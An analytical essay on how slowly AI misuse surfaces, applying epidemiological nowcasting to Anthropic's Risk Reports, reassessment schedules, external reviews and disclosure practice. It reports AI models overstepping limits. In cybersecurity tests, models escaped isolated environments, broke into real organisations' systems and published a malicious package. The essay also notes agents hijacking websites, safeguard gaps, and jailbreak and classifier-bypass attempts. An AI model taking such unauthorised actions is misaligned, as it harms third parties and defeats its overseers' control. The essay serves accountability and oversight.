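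With a visible share of v, the upper bound on expected cases becomes 3/v. That is about 11 cases at 27%, about 5 at 57%, and still almost 4 at 80%. Opus 4.7 had a successor after 42 days, and a clean record on that day would have been compatible with up to 15 expected cases.

A clean record also fits a model that nobody misused, so the bound is not an estimate. But it shows how poorly the record distinguishes a model that was misused from one that was not. If five cases were expected to begin in a model's first 60 days, investigators who could see everything would have less than a 1% chance of finding none. With a visible share of 27%, the chance would be about 26%. A system card that reports no known misuse of the previous model, two months after that model's release, is therefore weak evidence that misuse was rare.

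### The parallel with epidemiology

Epidemiologists have a similar problem during an outbreak, because people fall ill days or weeks before a health authority hears about them. Correcting for this delay is called nowcasting. *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* traces the problem of not-yet-reported cases to the HIV/AIDS outbreak, and defines the reporting delay as the time from disease onset to the official report.

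*Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) describes the data as a "reporting triangle". Each row is a day on which events occurred, and each column is a number of days' delay. Rows for older days are complete, while today's row has one entry, so the known numbers form a triangle. Statisticians use the complete rows to learn how quickly reports usually arrive, then estimate the missing entries. For example, if 40% of cases are usually reported within three days, and 10 people who fell ill three days ago are on record, the best estimate for that day is 10 / 0.4 = 25 cases. The visible share makes the same correction for a model's whole time on sale. When the count is zero, dividing by the share still gives zero, so a clean record needs an upper bound instead.

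Like the calculation above, the model in *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (2023) uses a Poisson distribution for the number of cases that begin on a given date and assigns a probability to each possible delay. However, its delay probabilities can change over time, for instance when the reporting process changes or health authorities are overloaded. A developer's delays would also change after a new classifier or a rush of cases.

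Epidemiologists also know that delays are easy to underestimate from the cases on record, because the slow cases are not on record yet. If the true mean delay is 90 days, the cases that surface in a model's first 60 days will have an average delay of only 18 days. Even after nine months, the average would be 55 days. A developer that reported "we find misuse within three weeks" based on a new model could be underestimating the delay by a factor of five.

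Delays also differ by disease, from several days for influenza and Ebola to months for tuberculosis and years for AIDS, according to *Nowcast-It*. Delays for misuse vary about as much, from a biology request that a classifier blocks immediately to the fake news sites that took a year to become public. A health agency would not use influenza delays to correct AIDS figures, and a developer should also estimate delays separately for cyberattacks, biology and influence operations.

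Nowcasting works because health authorities record onset and report dates for many people. Threat reports give both dates for only a few cases, so outsiders cannot do the calculation properly, but the developer could, using its account records.

### Growing use, undetected cases and uneven delays

**Growing use.** The mpox model assumes that daily events change exponentially, and misuse of a popular new model might do the same. If cases double every 30 days and the mean delay is 90 days, the visible share is 22% after 60 days and levels off at about 32% by day 180. Waiting longer does not help while the growth continues, because about half of all cases would always have begun in the past month. After 180 days, the upper bound for a clean record would be between 9 and 10 expected cases, compared with 5 at a constant rate.

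Nowcasting corrects for late reports but not for cases that nobody will ever report. If investigators eventually find only half of all misuse, every upper bound doubles. It becomes about 22 cases after 60 days and is still 6 after many years with no reported cases. The true fraction is unknown, but it is probably well below 100%, because Anthropic needed outside tips to find some operations. A developer could estimate it by planting realistic test cases and counting how many its investigators find.

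**Uneven delays.** Suppose half of all cases surface after 10 days on average and the other half after 170, so the overall mean is still 90. After 60 days, 50% of cases are visible, compared with 27% if all cases had the same 90-day average. But the visible cases include 83% of the fast ones and only 16% of the slow ones. Someone reading the record would conclude that five in six cases are conspicuous and quick to catch, when only half are. If no cases had surfaced, the upper bound would be about 4 fast cases and 19 slow ones. The slow half probably contains many of the cases that matter most, such as patient espionage.

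### The absence of Fable and Mythos cases

Anthropic's September report contains almost no cases involving Fable or Mythos, but how much this proves depends partly on the wording. For cyber operations, Anthropic wrote that it found no malicious activity on these models. For the other areas, it wrote only that none of the cases in the report involved them, apart from one distillation case, and the report covers only a selection of cases.

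Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, 83 days before the window closed. If misuse took a mean of 90 days to surface, about 35% of cases would have been visible by then, so finding none was compatible with an expected total of up to 9. That upper limit is between 4 and 5 for a mean delay of 30 days, and 15 for 180 days. These figures are slightly generous, because Anthropic suspended access to both models for a time after launch.

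Anthropic's own explanation for the cyber operations is **stronger safeguards**, and there is decent evidence for it. Fable's classifiers, which divert risky requests to an older Opus model, cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. Anthropic reported that the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, in tests that did not include attempts to evade the classifiers. An external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (one method that defeats the safeguards across many requests) in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Zhipu also switched from Fable to models it considered less well protected, which is evidence from real use.

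Opus 5 had been out for only 38 days when the window closed, but the report still included one case from it, the grant application on poxviruses. Fable 5 had been out for more than twice as long, and its classifiers would probably have diverted that request because they covered most biology. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that lack of time is not the full explanation.

The classifiers cannot explain everything, though. They cover three of the report's seven areas fairly directly, but do not target influence operations, surveillance, scams or most conventional weapons work. Rerouting could also hide some attempts to misuse Fable 5, because investigators might record a harmful request as Opus misuse if Opus 4.8 answered it.

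**Restricted or costly access** is a strong explanation for why little misuse of Mythos has surfaced. *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos, began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, and that Anthropic said in June it was adding about 150 more. With so few users, all of them vetted, misuse should be rare. One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to a pre-release Claude model, but Anthropic says every attempt failed.

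Restricted access explains much less about Fable 5, which anyone could use through the API from the first day. Its price may have put some people off. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens (small chunks of text) and $50 per million output tokens, five times what Anthropic charged for Sonnet 5 until the end of August. The Chinese studio behind the fake dating profiles sent about 2.4 million messages in two weeks, and had little reason to pay five times as much for small talk. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August risk assessment, also refers to a relatively low adoption rate for Fable 5, which should mean fewer cases of misuse.

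But price does not deter people who use someone else's account. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group used a stolen API key to run attacks for about three weeks, and the hacktivist used only stolen keys. A stolen key with access to Fable would have cost them nothing extra. Price therefore explains the absence of scams and bulk propaganda better than it explains the absence of serious hacking.

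The calculation above shows that too little time could by itself explain a clean record if only a handful of cases had begun. This is most plausible for slow operations. An espionage group that had built its tools around Opus would need a reason to switch to Fable 5 and time to adapt, and its activity there might then take months to stand out. Time explains less about hacking attempts, which the classifiers should flag quickly. Anthropic also keeps business customers' traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, so investigators can look for patterns across requests.

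The best explanation probably differs by model and by type of misuse. Restricted access is enough to explain the Mythos record. For hacking and dangerous biology on Fable, the safeguards probably explain much of the clean record, partly because they pushed people to other models. For scams, surveillance and influence operations on Fable, cost and lack of time are more likely explanations, and the clean record is weak evidence of safety.

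Anthropic has since changed several of the conditions behind that record. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) estimates that Fable 5.1 costs 25% less than Fable 5 for typical work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that Opus 5.5 matches Fable 5.1 on most work and costs 40% less to run than Opus 5, though it also has the safeguards developed for the most capable models. Companies with enterprise subscriptions can now use Mythos 5.2 through a code-scanning product without joining the verification programme, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable 5.2 blocks about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, although Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust.

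These changes should help distinguish between the explanations. If cost and restricted access kept misuse away, cases should start to appear as prices fall and more people gain access. If the safeguards prevented misuse, Anthropic should keep seeing blocked attempts and few successes, and it could publish both numbers for each model. If misuse had too little time to surface, later threat reports should include cases that began on Fable 5 between June and August.

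That last test could still miss some misuse, however. Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that it would delete the stored business traffic after 30 days in almost all cases. If someone misused Fable 5 through a business account in June, stopped, and attracted no suspicion by the end of July, investigators would have little evidence left, and the case might never appear in a report.

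## Reassessing risk on a schedule as well as at each release

When a developer releases a model, almost none of the model's misuse is visible yet, because hardly anyone outside the company has used it. The system card published that day can rely only on tests and on what happened with earlier models. If the developer assesses only new releases, it has no set time to reconsider older models in light of how people have used them. Under rolling reassessment, the developer repeats the risk assessment of all its deployed models on a schedule, whether or not it has released a new one.

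Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a detailed public example of scheduled reassessment. It requires a periodic "Risk Report" in addition to system cards. The policy is voluntary and covers only catastrophic risks, the most severe harms that advanced AI could cause, such as existential threats. The rules described here are from version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

### What the policy requires

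Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report has a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication, and Anthropic claims the assessment is complete up to that date. It may include later information but does not guarantee that this information is complete.

A report covers every model publicly available on the coverage date. It also covers some models that Anthropic runs only internally, if they pose much greater risks than the models in earlier reports. For each model, Anthropic has to present the evidence about its capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place and how well they work, and the remaining risk. It may analyse similar models together. When Anthropic publicly releases a significantly more capable model, it must also analyse that model separately, outside the schedule.

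Anthropic must also report noteworthy cases in which its safeguards changed or departed from what the previous report described, and explain how they affected the level of risk. For the riskier internal models it deployed between reports, it has to judge whether the decision to deploy still looks reasonable given what has been learned since. This second requirement does not cover public releases, which matter more for misuse. The next report still covers a superseded model if it is still sold, but Anthropic does not have to say whether it would make the same release decision again.

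The schedule is firmer than some other parts of the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to publishing the reports, but the safety goals in its separate roadmap are explicitly not hard commitments. Anthropic can still rewrite the policy, however. It completely revised the text in February 2026 and then amended it four times by July.

### What a second look adds

The visible-share formula gives a rough estimate of how much a developer gains by reassessing risk. The August 2026 Risk Report had a coverage date of 15 July. If Anthropic takes the full six months to publish the next report, it would appear on 14 February 2027, and its coverage date could be as early as 15 January. The table assumes, as before, that misuse takes 90 days on average to surface.

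| Model | Days since release on 15 July 2026 | Visible share | Days since release on 15 January 2027 | Visible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 160 | 53% | 344 | 74% |
| Opus 4.8 | 48 | 22% | 232 | 64% |
| Fable 5 | 36 | 18% | 220 | 63% |
| Opus 5 | Not yet released | – | 175 | 56% |

For Fable 5, the visible share more than triples between the two dates. If investigators had found no misuse of it by July, there could still have been up to about 17 expected cases. If they still had found none by January, that limit would fall to about 5. The gain is much smaller for Opus 4.6, which had already been out for more than five months by July. The table assumes that new cases start at a steady rate. If customers leave an old model for its successor, most of its misuse will surface sooner than these figures suggest.

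### How out of date the latest report can be

The information in a Risk Report can be about seven months old by the time the next one appears, because up to six months can pass between reports and each can be published up to 30 days after its coverage date. For the August report, the limit is 214 days. With a six-month cycle and a 30-day lag, the latest report would be about 122 days out of date on average. A three-month cycle would reduce that to about 76 days.

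Seven months is a long time given how often Anthropic releases models. Between the August report's coverage date and 9 November, Anthropic released eight models on six dates. Someone relying on that report at the start of December would have had no assessment of any of them, and the coverage date would have been 139 days old.

The reports also tend to miss models while they are new. Anthropic published the August report 21 days after it released Opus 5, but as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out, the report's coverage date fell before that release. Opus 5 had a successor by 22 September, and under the three-month minimum the next report could not have had a coverage date before 15 October. Opus 5 was therefore the newest Opus model only between coverage dates, as Opus 4.7 had been in the spring. Opus 4.8 was the newest on the August report's coverage date, but Opus 5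 had replaced it by the time the report came out.

Anthropic introduced coverage dates only a week before the one it used for its August report. It said it wanted Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay applicable for several months, without having to include very recent changes at short notice. Under the earlier wording, the August report would presumably have had to cover Opus 5.

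Still, a 30-day limit is an improvement on Anthropic's first attempt. Its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) assessed Opus 4 largely on evidence up to 20 August 2025, but Anthropic did not finalise the report until 26 October, 67 days later. By then the company had released Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5.

A developer can also include evidence from after the coverage date if it thinks the evidence matters enough. In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the reason was recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. According to a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, the earliest incident happened in April and went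 undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, eight days after the coverage date, and the findings affected a published rating within 22 days. The incidents were failures of Anthropic's own testing and involved no malicious user, but nothing in the policy would prevent a developer from handling a serious misuse case as quickly.

### The correction to the February report

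Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first under the new policy, rated four threat models. Two ratings had changed by the second report, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), whose writer was interested mainly in cybersecurity.

| Threat model | February rating | What changed in August |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models (renamed "misalignment in high-stakes settings") | Very low but not negligible | Raised to low |
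| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, according to rud.is |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible | February rating corrected to low |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty | No change in level, by rud.is' count |

The second row is uncertain because rud.is describes the automated research rating as staying at "low", but the February report put it at "very low". If rud.is is right about the August rating, three of the four ratings rose.

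The third row is the most useful for judging rolling reassessment, because Anthropic changed its view of a risk it had already assessed. In May 2025 it began using classifiers on its more capable models to block help with biological weapons. But until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to Claude or rate its answers to produce training data. The Next Web reports that a setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access during those eleven months, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many of the vendors could not have screened out even a relatively unskilled attacker.

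The February report came out while this gap was still open, and Anthropic had not considered the platforms a source of risk. Anyone who read the report would have concluded that the classifiers covered the traffic that mattered.

To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Sonnet 5 screen every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of which Anthropic's own teams had produced. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers so that the developer can fix the weakness. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

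This is decent evidence, since the screening covered all the affected traffic. But people read fewer than 100 transcripts out of 133 million exchanges, so the conclusion depends heavily on how often Sonnet 5 missed something harmful. The red-teaming sample is the weakest part. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April 2026, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Their harmful requests would have looked like part of the job. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 that Sonnet 5 had flagged, finding no misuse in them only rules out, at 95% confidence, a misuse rate above about one in ten among the flagged transcripts, so up to about 36 harmful ones could have remained unread.

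Anthropic corrected the February rating even though it had found no clear misuse. It had learned that a safeguard was missing and that it had not noticed for eleven months, and it said the discovery made other unknown problems of the same kind more likely. This is a sensible way to treat late evidence, because a developer that waited for proof of harm would have left the rating unchanged.

However, the correction was slow to reach the public. The classifiers were running on the platforms by the end of April, so at least 106 days passed before the August report explained the gap. Anthropic released new models on four dates during that time.

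The August report also described a more deliberate breach. In April, an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw to get an API key, which they used to run models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could access Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological requests. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and found no theft of model weights or customer data. The public again learned about it months later.

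### Outside review arrives later still

Anthropic is still experimenting with outside review of its Risk Reports. Its policy requires a full external review only if a report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has removed too much from the public version for readers to judge the conclusions. Anthropic activated part of the policy in November 2026, according to a *Financial Times* story relayed by Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). If that part was the automated research threshold, the next report may need a full review.

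The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in choosing Anthropic's board, has been able to request a review since April 2026. It did not request one for the August report. thezvi, who welcomed the report overall, thought the Trust should at least request one next time.

When a review takes place, Anthropic gives the reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Because the report also has a 30-day coverage lag, the evidence is about two months old when the review appears, even if everyone meets their deadlines.

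The first review took longer. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the February report's section on automated research and published its conclusions on 8 May, at least 69 days after the report. The section focused on Opus 4.6, which by then was neither Anthropic's most capable model nor its newest Opus. Anthropic had published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the more capable Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Opus 4.7 had replaced Opus 4.6 on 16 April.

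The review's content was still valuable. METR agreed that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research, but it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also argued that AI could speed up AI research substantially, and so contribute to the risk, well before fully automating it. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

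METR reached the same conclusion as Anthropic because it had evidence from after the release. It had run its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any major field of research. The delay gave METR better evidence, but by then Opus 4.6 was no longer the newest model. A late review could be even more useful for misuse, because more cases would have come to light. But a review published after the next release comes too late to inform that release.

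METR may be producing these reviews more regularly. In late October 2026, thezvi noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR had questioned a Risk Report's methodology and again agreed that the risk was low. If the Risk Report was the August one, Anthropic had released models on four more dates since publishing it.

Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing external reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report. That would let the findings influence decisions, but it would be difficult under the current rules. A review that took the full 30 days would use up all the time allowed between the coverage date and publication, leaving Anthropic no time to respond. Anthropic would have to give reviewers an early draft or accept an older coverage date.

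### Do the reports include evidence of misuse?

The policy does not require Anthropic to include its threat findings in a Risk Report. The required evidence on each model consists of tests of its capabilities and behaviour, plus other evidence "as appropriate". Anthropic could include misuse cases as other evidence or in its discussion of how well the safeguards work. But it does not have to report how many cases it found on each model, when they began, or how they affected a rating.

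The biology assessment counts threat intelligence as a safeguard. The February report lists it with classifiers, access controls, bug bounties and rapid response among the protections for Anthropic's more capable models. Its main purpose there is to find jailbreaks. The report shows that Anthropic investigates misuse, but the investigators' findings are in the separate threat report.

Anthropic knew about the chikungunya case in May, so it could have considered the case in the August Risk Report. But the public did not learn about the case until 27 days after that report, so outside readers in August could not have asked whether the biology rating accounted for it. If Anthropic had published the threat report first, outsiders could at least have compared the two reports.

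The case of the bird flu researcher, who used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, shows how the scope rules can exclude relevant findings. In February, Anthropic treated Sonnet 4 as the most capable of its models that had only the lighter level of protection. The August report did not have to cover Sonnet 4, because Anthropic had retired it a month before the coverage date. Haiku 4.5 remained in scope. The finding fits the February assessment, since the researcher got mainly clerical help. But the policy does not ensure that a future finding about a retired model, good or bad, will be compared with that model's rating.

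The gap is much larger for cyberattacks. The largest part of the September threat report concerns cyber operations, but the Risk Reports have no cyber threat model. Of the seven areas of misuse in the threat report, only biological misuse corresponds directly to a risk that Anthropic regularly reassesses under the policy.

Anthropic wants to keep the policy focused on its highest-priority risks, and it handles other harms through its usage policy and separate research. This is reasonable up to a point, since a fraud campaign is not a global catastrophe and covering every harm would make the Risk Report even longer. thezvi acknowledged the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own, but found it odd to leave them out and thought that Anthropic has to deal with them in practice.

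The case for including cyber risk is stronger than the case for including scams or propaganda. Anthropic argues in its threat report that AI helps attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources at every stage of an operation, so the main danger goes beyond new ways to break into software. This gradual increase in risk is hard to see in a single test before release, but easier to see in scheduled reassessments that compare cases over time. The restrictions on Fable and Mythos show that Anthropic already treats cyber risk as serious when it releases a model.

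So Anthropic's most regular reassessment covers the kinds of misuse with the least evidence from real use. The reports are probably still worth having for biology, where the potential harm is greatest and even a few cases matter. But they do little to reduce the evidence delay for most of the cases Anthropic's investigators find.

### Other developers' policies

Other leading developers have been less specific about timing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) mainly tied assessments to new models and to significant changes in a model's capabilities or use. Neither version promised a regular public report on all deployed models. Evidence of misuse could prompt a reassessment under either framework, but neither set a deadline for one. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to update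 their reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria, derived from risk management standards in AI and other high-risk industries, to assess what the frameworks commit the companies to do. These commitments matter more now that legislators use the frameworks as a point of reference. The assessment dates from December 2025, two months before Anthropic introduced Risk Reports, so its score for Anthropic does not reflect the company's current reassessment schedule. A new edition could usefully give separate scores for whether a company reassesses old models by a fixed date, how old the evidence may be, and whether the company must take known misuse into account.

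### The cost of long reports

Frequent reassessment can leave less time for thorough testing. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required comprehensive tests every three months. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had led teams to prioritise frequent evaluations over more thorough tests and better methods. According to Anthropic (2026), its latest evaluations at the time had finished three days late, and the extra days had improved them. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the policy's lead author, similarly welcomes the end of some older requirements that had distorted the company's safety work, and supports both the Risk Reports and the move towards outside review.

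The February report is just over 100 pages long, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is 186. The section on sabotage took up 45 pages in February, and the equivalent section in August runs from page 17 to at least page 83. thezvi found the August report hard to get through, but said that almost all of it was meaningfully new and that it had changed his mind about the value of the exercise. The extra pages can include details, such as the contractor gap, that a developer under pressure to be brief might have left out.

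A long report is also hard to finish on time. Before publication, Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to review the draft of the misalignment section. The review took 24 minutes and was largely favourable, but it criticised one passage as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that some would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time.

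The coverage date left Anthropic no more time. The six-month limit would have allowed publication as late as 24 August, but 14 August was exactly 30 days after the coverage date. A few more days of work would have required a later coverage date, and any date from 24 July onwards would have brought Opus 5 into the report. A developer that releases a model every few weeks will often have to choose between finishing its current analysis and starting on another model.

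Much of the length comes from arguments that change slowly, such as the case that a model would be caught if it tried to sabotage research. Findings about misuse change faster and take up less space. Anthropic could keep the long arguments on a six-month schedule and update a few pages of figures every three months, listing for each model the cases found, the dates they began, the attempts blocked and any safeguard that had stopped working. That table would have shown readers the contractor gap in May or June and given outside investigators the start dates they need to estimate how much misuse has not yet been found.

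## Interim risk notes between full assessments

An interim risk note is a short, dated, provisional statement of changed risk that a developer issues between full assessments. It is meant to get a finding to customers, outside evaluators and other developers while they can still act on it. The cases in Anthropic's September threat report were 147 days old on average. If Anthropic had published a note on each case within 30 days of disrupting it, readers would have learned of the cases almost four months sooner on average, a period in which Anthropic releases about two Opus models.

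A note can be brief because it covers only what has changed. The developer needs to state six things:

| Part of the note | What the developer states | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage date | The last day of the records that investigators searched, and any records they left out | Readers assume the search was complete |
| Models affected | Each version involved, whether it is still on sale, and whether its successors share the same weakness | Outsiders cannot tell whether the finding applies to the current model |
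| Findings and confidence | What investigators observed, kept apart from how they interpret it, with a level of confidence for each interpretation | One wrong interpretation discredits the facts as well |
| Action taken | Bans, safeguard changes and warnings to others, and any work still unfinished | Customers assume the developer has fixed the problem |
| What would change the judgement | Findings that would raise or lower the risk rating | The developer can explain away whatever it finds next |
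| Replacement date | The day by which a new note or a full report will replace this one | A provisional judgement becomes permanent |

Confidence matters most when investigators have found no misuse. Suppose a developer finds a new kind of fraud on one model but no cases on its successor, which has been available for 30 days. If misuse takes 90 days on average to surface, only about 15% of the successor's cases would be visible. Finding none would still be compatible with up to 20 expected cases. Whenever a developer reports no cases, it should say how long the model has been available.

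### Anthropic's off-cycle clause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already provides for some publications between Risk Reports. In a clause on "off-cycle updates", Anthropic promises to analyse the risks of an individual model in two situations. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. The second is when it determines that a model it uses internally could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of the models already analysed. A 30-day deadline for publication applies only in the second situation, and it runs from the day Anthropic reaches its conclusion, so taking a long time to reach one would not break the rule.

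Both triggers depend on a model's capabilities or risks, and new evidence of misuse of an already released model does not activate either one. The public trigger applies only at release. The internal trigger leaves out chemical and biological weapons, the only kind of misuse that Anthropic regularly assesses under the policy. The clause would therefore not have required an update on the chikungunya research or the bird flu researcher.

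Anthropic's policy would not have required an interim note on the missing biology classifiers on the contractor platforms. It requires Anthropic to report such lapses, but "generally via subsequent Risk Reports". Under a 30-day limit, Anthropic would have had to explain the gap by about 30 May, before three of the four releases that preceded the August report.

Anthropic is free to publish sooner, and its policy makes public disclosure optional elsewhere too. For example, when staff report a breach of the policy and Anthropic confirms that it involves a material safety risk, the company must promptly notify its board but only "may" notify the public. Anthropic could close most of the gap by adding a third trigger, a commitment to publish within 30 days of any finding that would change a published rating, whether the finding comes from real use or concerns a missing safeguard.

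### The Mythos Preview update

The closest existing example of an interim note is the risk update on Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic published on 7 April 2026. It covers misalignment and expressly excludes intentional misuse, so it is useful here mainly for its form. The update is about 60 pages long, but a one-page table near the front gives the threat model, the AI model, its current uses and behaviour, the safeguards, the planned improvements and an overall rating. The rating was "very low, but higher than for previous models". The comparison is helpful because it shows readers that the risk rose even though the label stayed the same.

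A separate update was worthwhile because Anthropic deprecated Mythos Preview five weeks before the coverage date of the next Risk Report. Without the update, readers would have had only the system card to rely on while the model was current.

On 10 April Anthropic published a corrected version with a list of changes. It clarified that its testers had tried to defeat only one key component of the system that monitors training. Anthropic also described another change as a clarification, but this one weakened a main conclusion. Anthropic had originally stated that it had an achievable path to keeping risks low, but in the corrected text it claims an achievable path to "significant improvement", and only for the kinds of misalignment it had already identified in Mythos Preview. The overstatement stood for only three days, and readers could use the list of changes to find the affected passages.

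The update is weaker on what would change the judgement. Its section on that subject is a single paragraph and includes no particular finding that would do so. Anthropic wrote that it would probably redo the analysis for new training runs that could change the overall rating, but gave no date.

Outside reviewers can also work faster on a narrow document. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which has versions dated 11 February and 3 March. METR published its reviews on 12 March, 29 days after the date of the first version, whereas its review of one section of the February Risk Report took at least 69 days. But because Anthropic revised the sabotage report, METR had to write a second version of its review and explain the differences.

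### Key Updates to the International AI Safety Report

Independent experts have also started publishing between full assessments. The first International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, and its writers issued a "Key Update" later that year, before the second full report in February 2026. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving too fast for an annual report to capture the changes and the risks.

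Bengio and colleagues noted that since the start of the year, the best systems had gone from about 5% to about 25% correct on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields. Between January and August, the software and research tasks that the best systems could complete in half of their attempts had grown from about 40 minutes long to over two hours. They also worried that people quickly get used to new capabilities and then find it hard to judge how fast new ones are arriving.

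The Key Update kept the full report's expert input and the backing of 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. It therefore has more authority than a company's own note, but it is a poor format for urgent findings because so many people have to contribute. Its evidence also comes mostly from tests and surveys. A group like this could still collect several companies' notes and judge whether they describe the same problem, which no single developer can do.

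### How one disclosure prompted another

In July 2026 two developers reported, nine days apart, that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. No customer or outside attacker had asked for the break-ins, so this was model behaviour rather than user misuse. The episode is still a well-documented case of one developer's disclosure leading another to search its own records.

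On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic began its own review in response, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and Fortune (2026).

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found six runs, across three incidents, in which Claude had got into outside organisations' systems. Claude was doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, which involve breaking into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. In the most serious incident, Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Mythos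 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems during a test, but nobody at Anthropic notices until August |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents in Anthropic's first disclosure takes place |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face incident |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its review and stops all cyber evaluations |
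| 24 July | Anthropic identifies all three incidents, and releases Opus 5 |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies its testing partner and the three affected organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its first account |
| 31 August | Anthropic publishes a follow-up on the changes it has made |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident and withdraws some of its July claims |

The April incident had gone unnoticed for between 84 and 113 days when the review began, but Anthropic found it within a day. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either. Anthropic described its review as proactive, but Casar (2026) argued in a letter to the company that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The dates support Casar, since Anthropic started looking only two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

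OpenAI's disclosure was useful to Anthropic because it described a type of failure Anthropic could look for in its own logs, even without a complete explanation of why OpenAI's models had behaved as they did. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that advised clients on the incidents, noted that two disclosures in nine days show that the risk is no longer hypothetical, but do not establish an industry pattern. Anthropic encouraged other developers to do similar reviews.

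The same approach could work for misuse. If a developer described how a group divided a harmful project into harmless-looking requests, others could search for the same pattern. Developers already warn each other privately, as Anthropic did over the chikungunya research, but a private warning reaches only the companies the sender knows are affected.

Whether to publish is still largely up to each company. OpenAI chose not to disclose an incident in which its agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other websites until Reuters reported it (The Straits Times, *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*). OpenAI said there was no clear standard yet for reporting such incidents and promised a framework (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). Anthropic is also setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about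 model behaviour, with criteria for what to report and when. Neither plan is specifically about misuse, but both companies could extend theirs to cover it.

### Early errors

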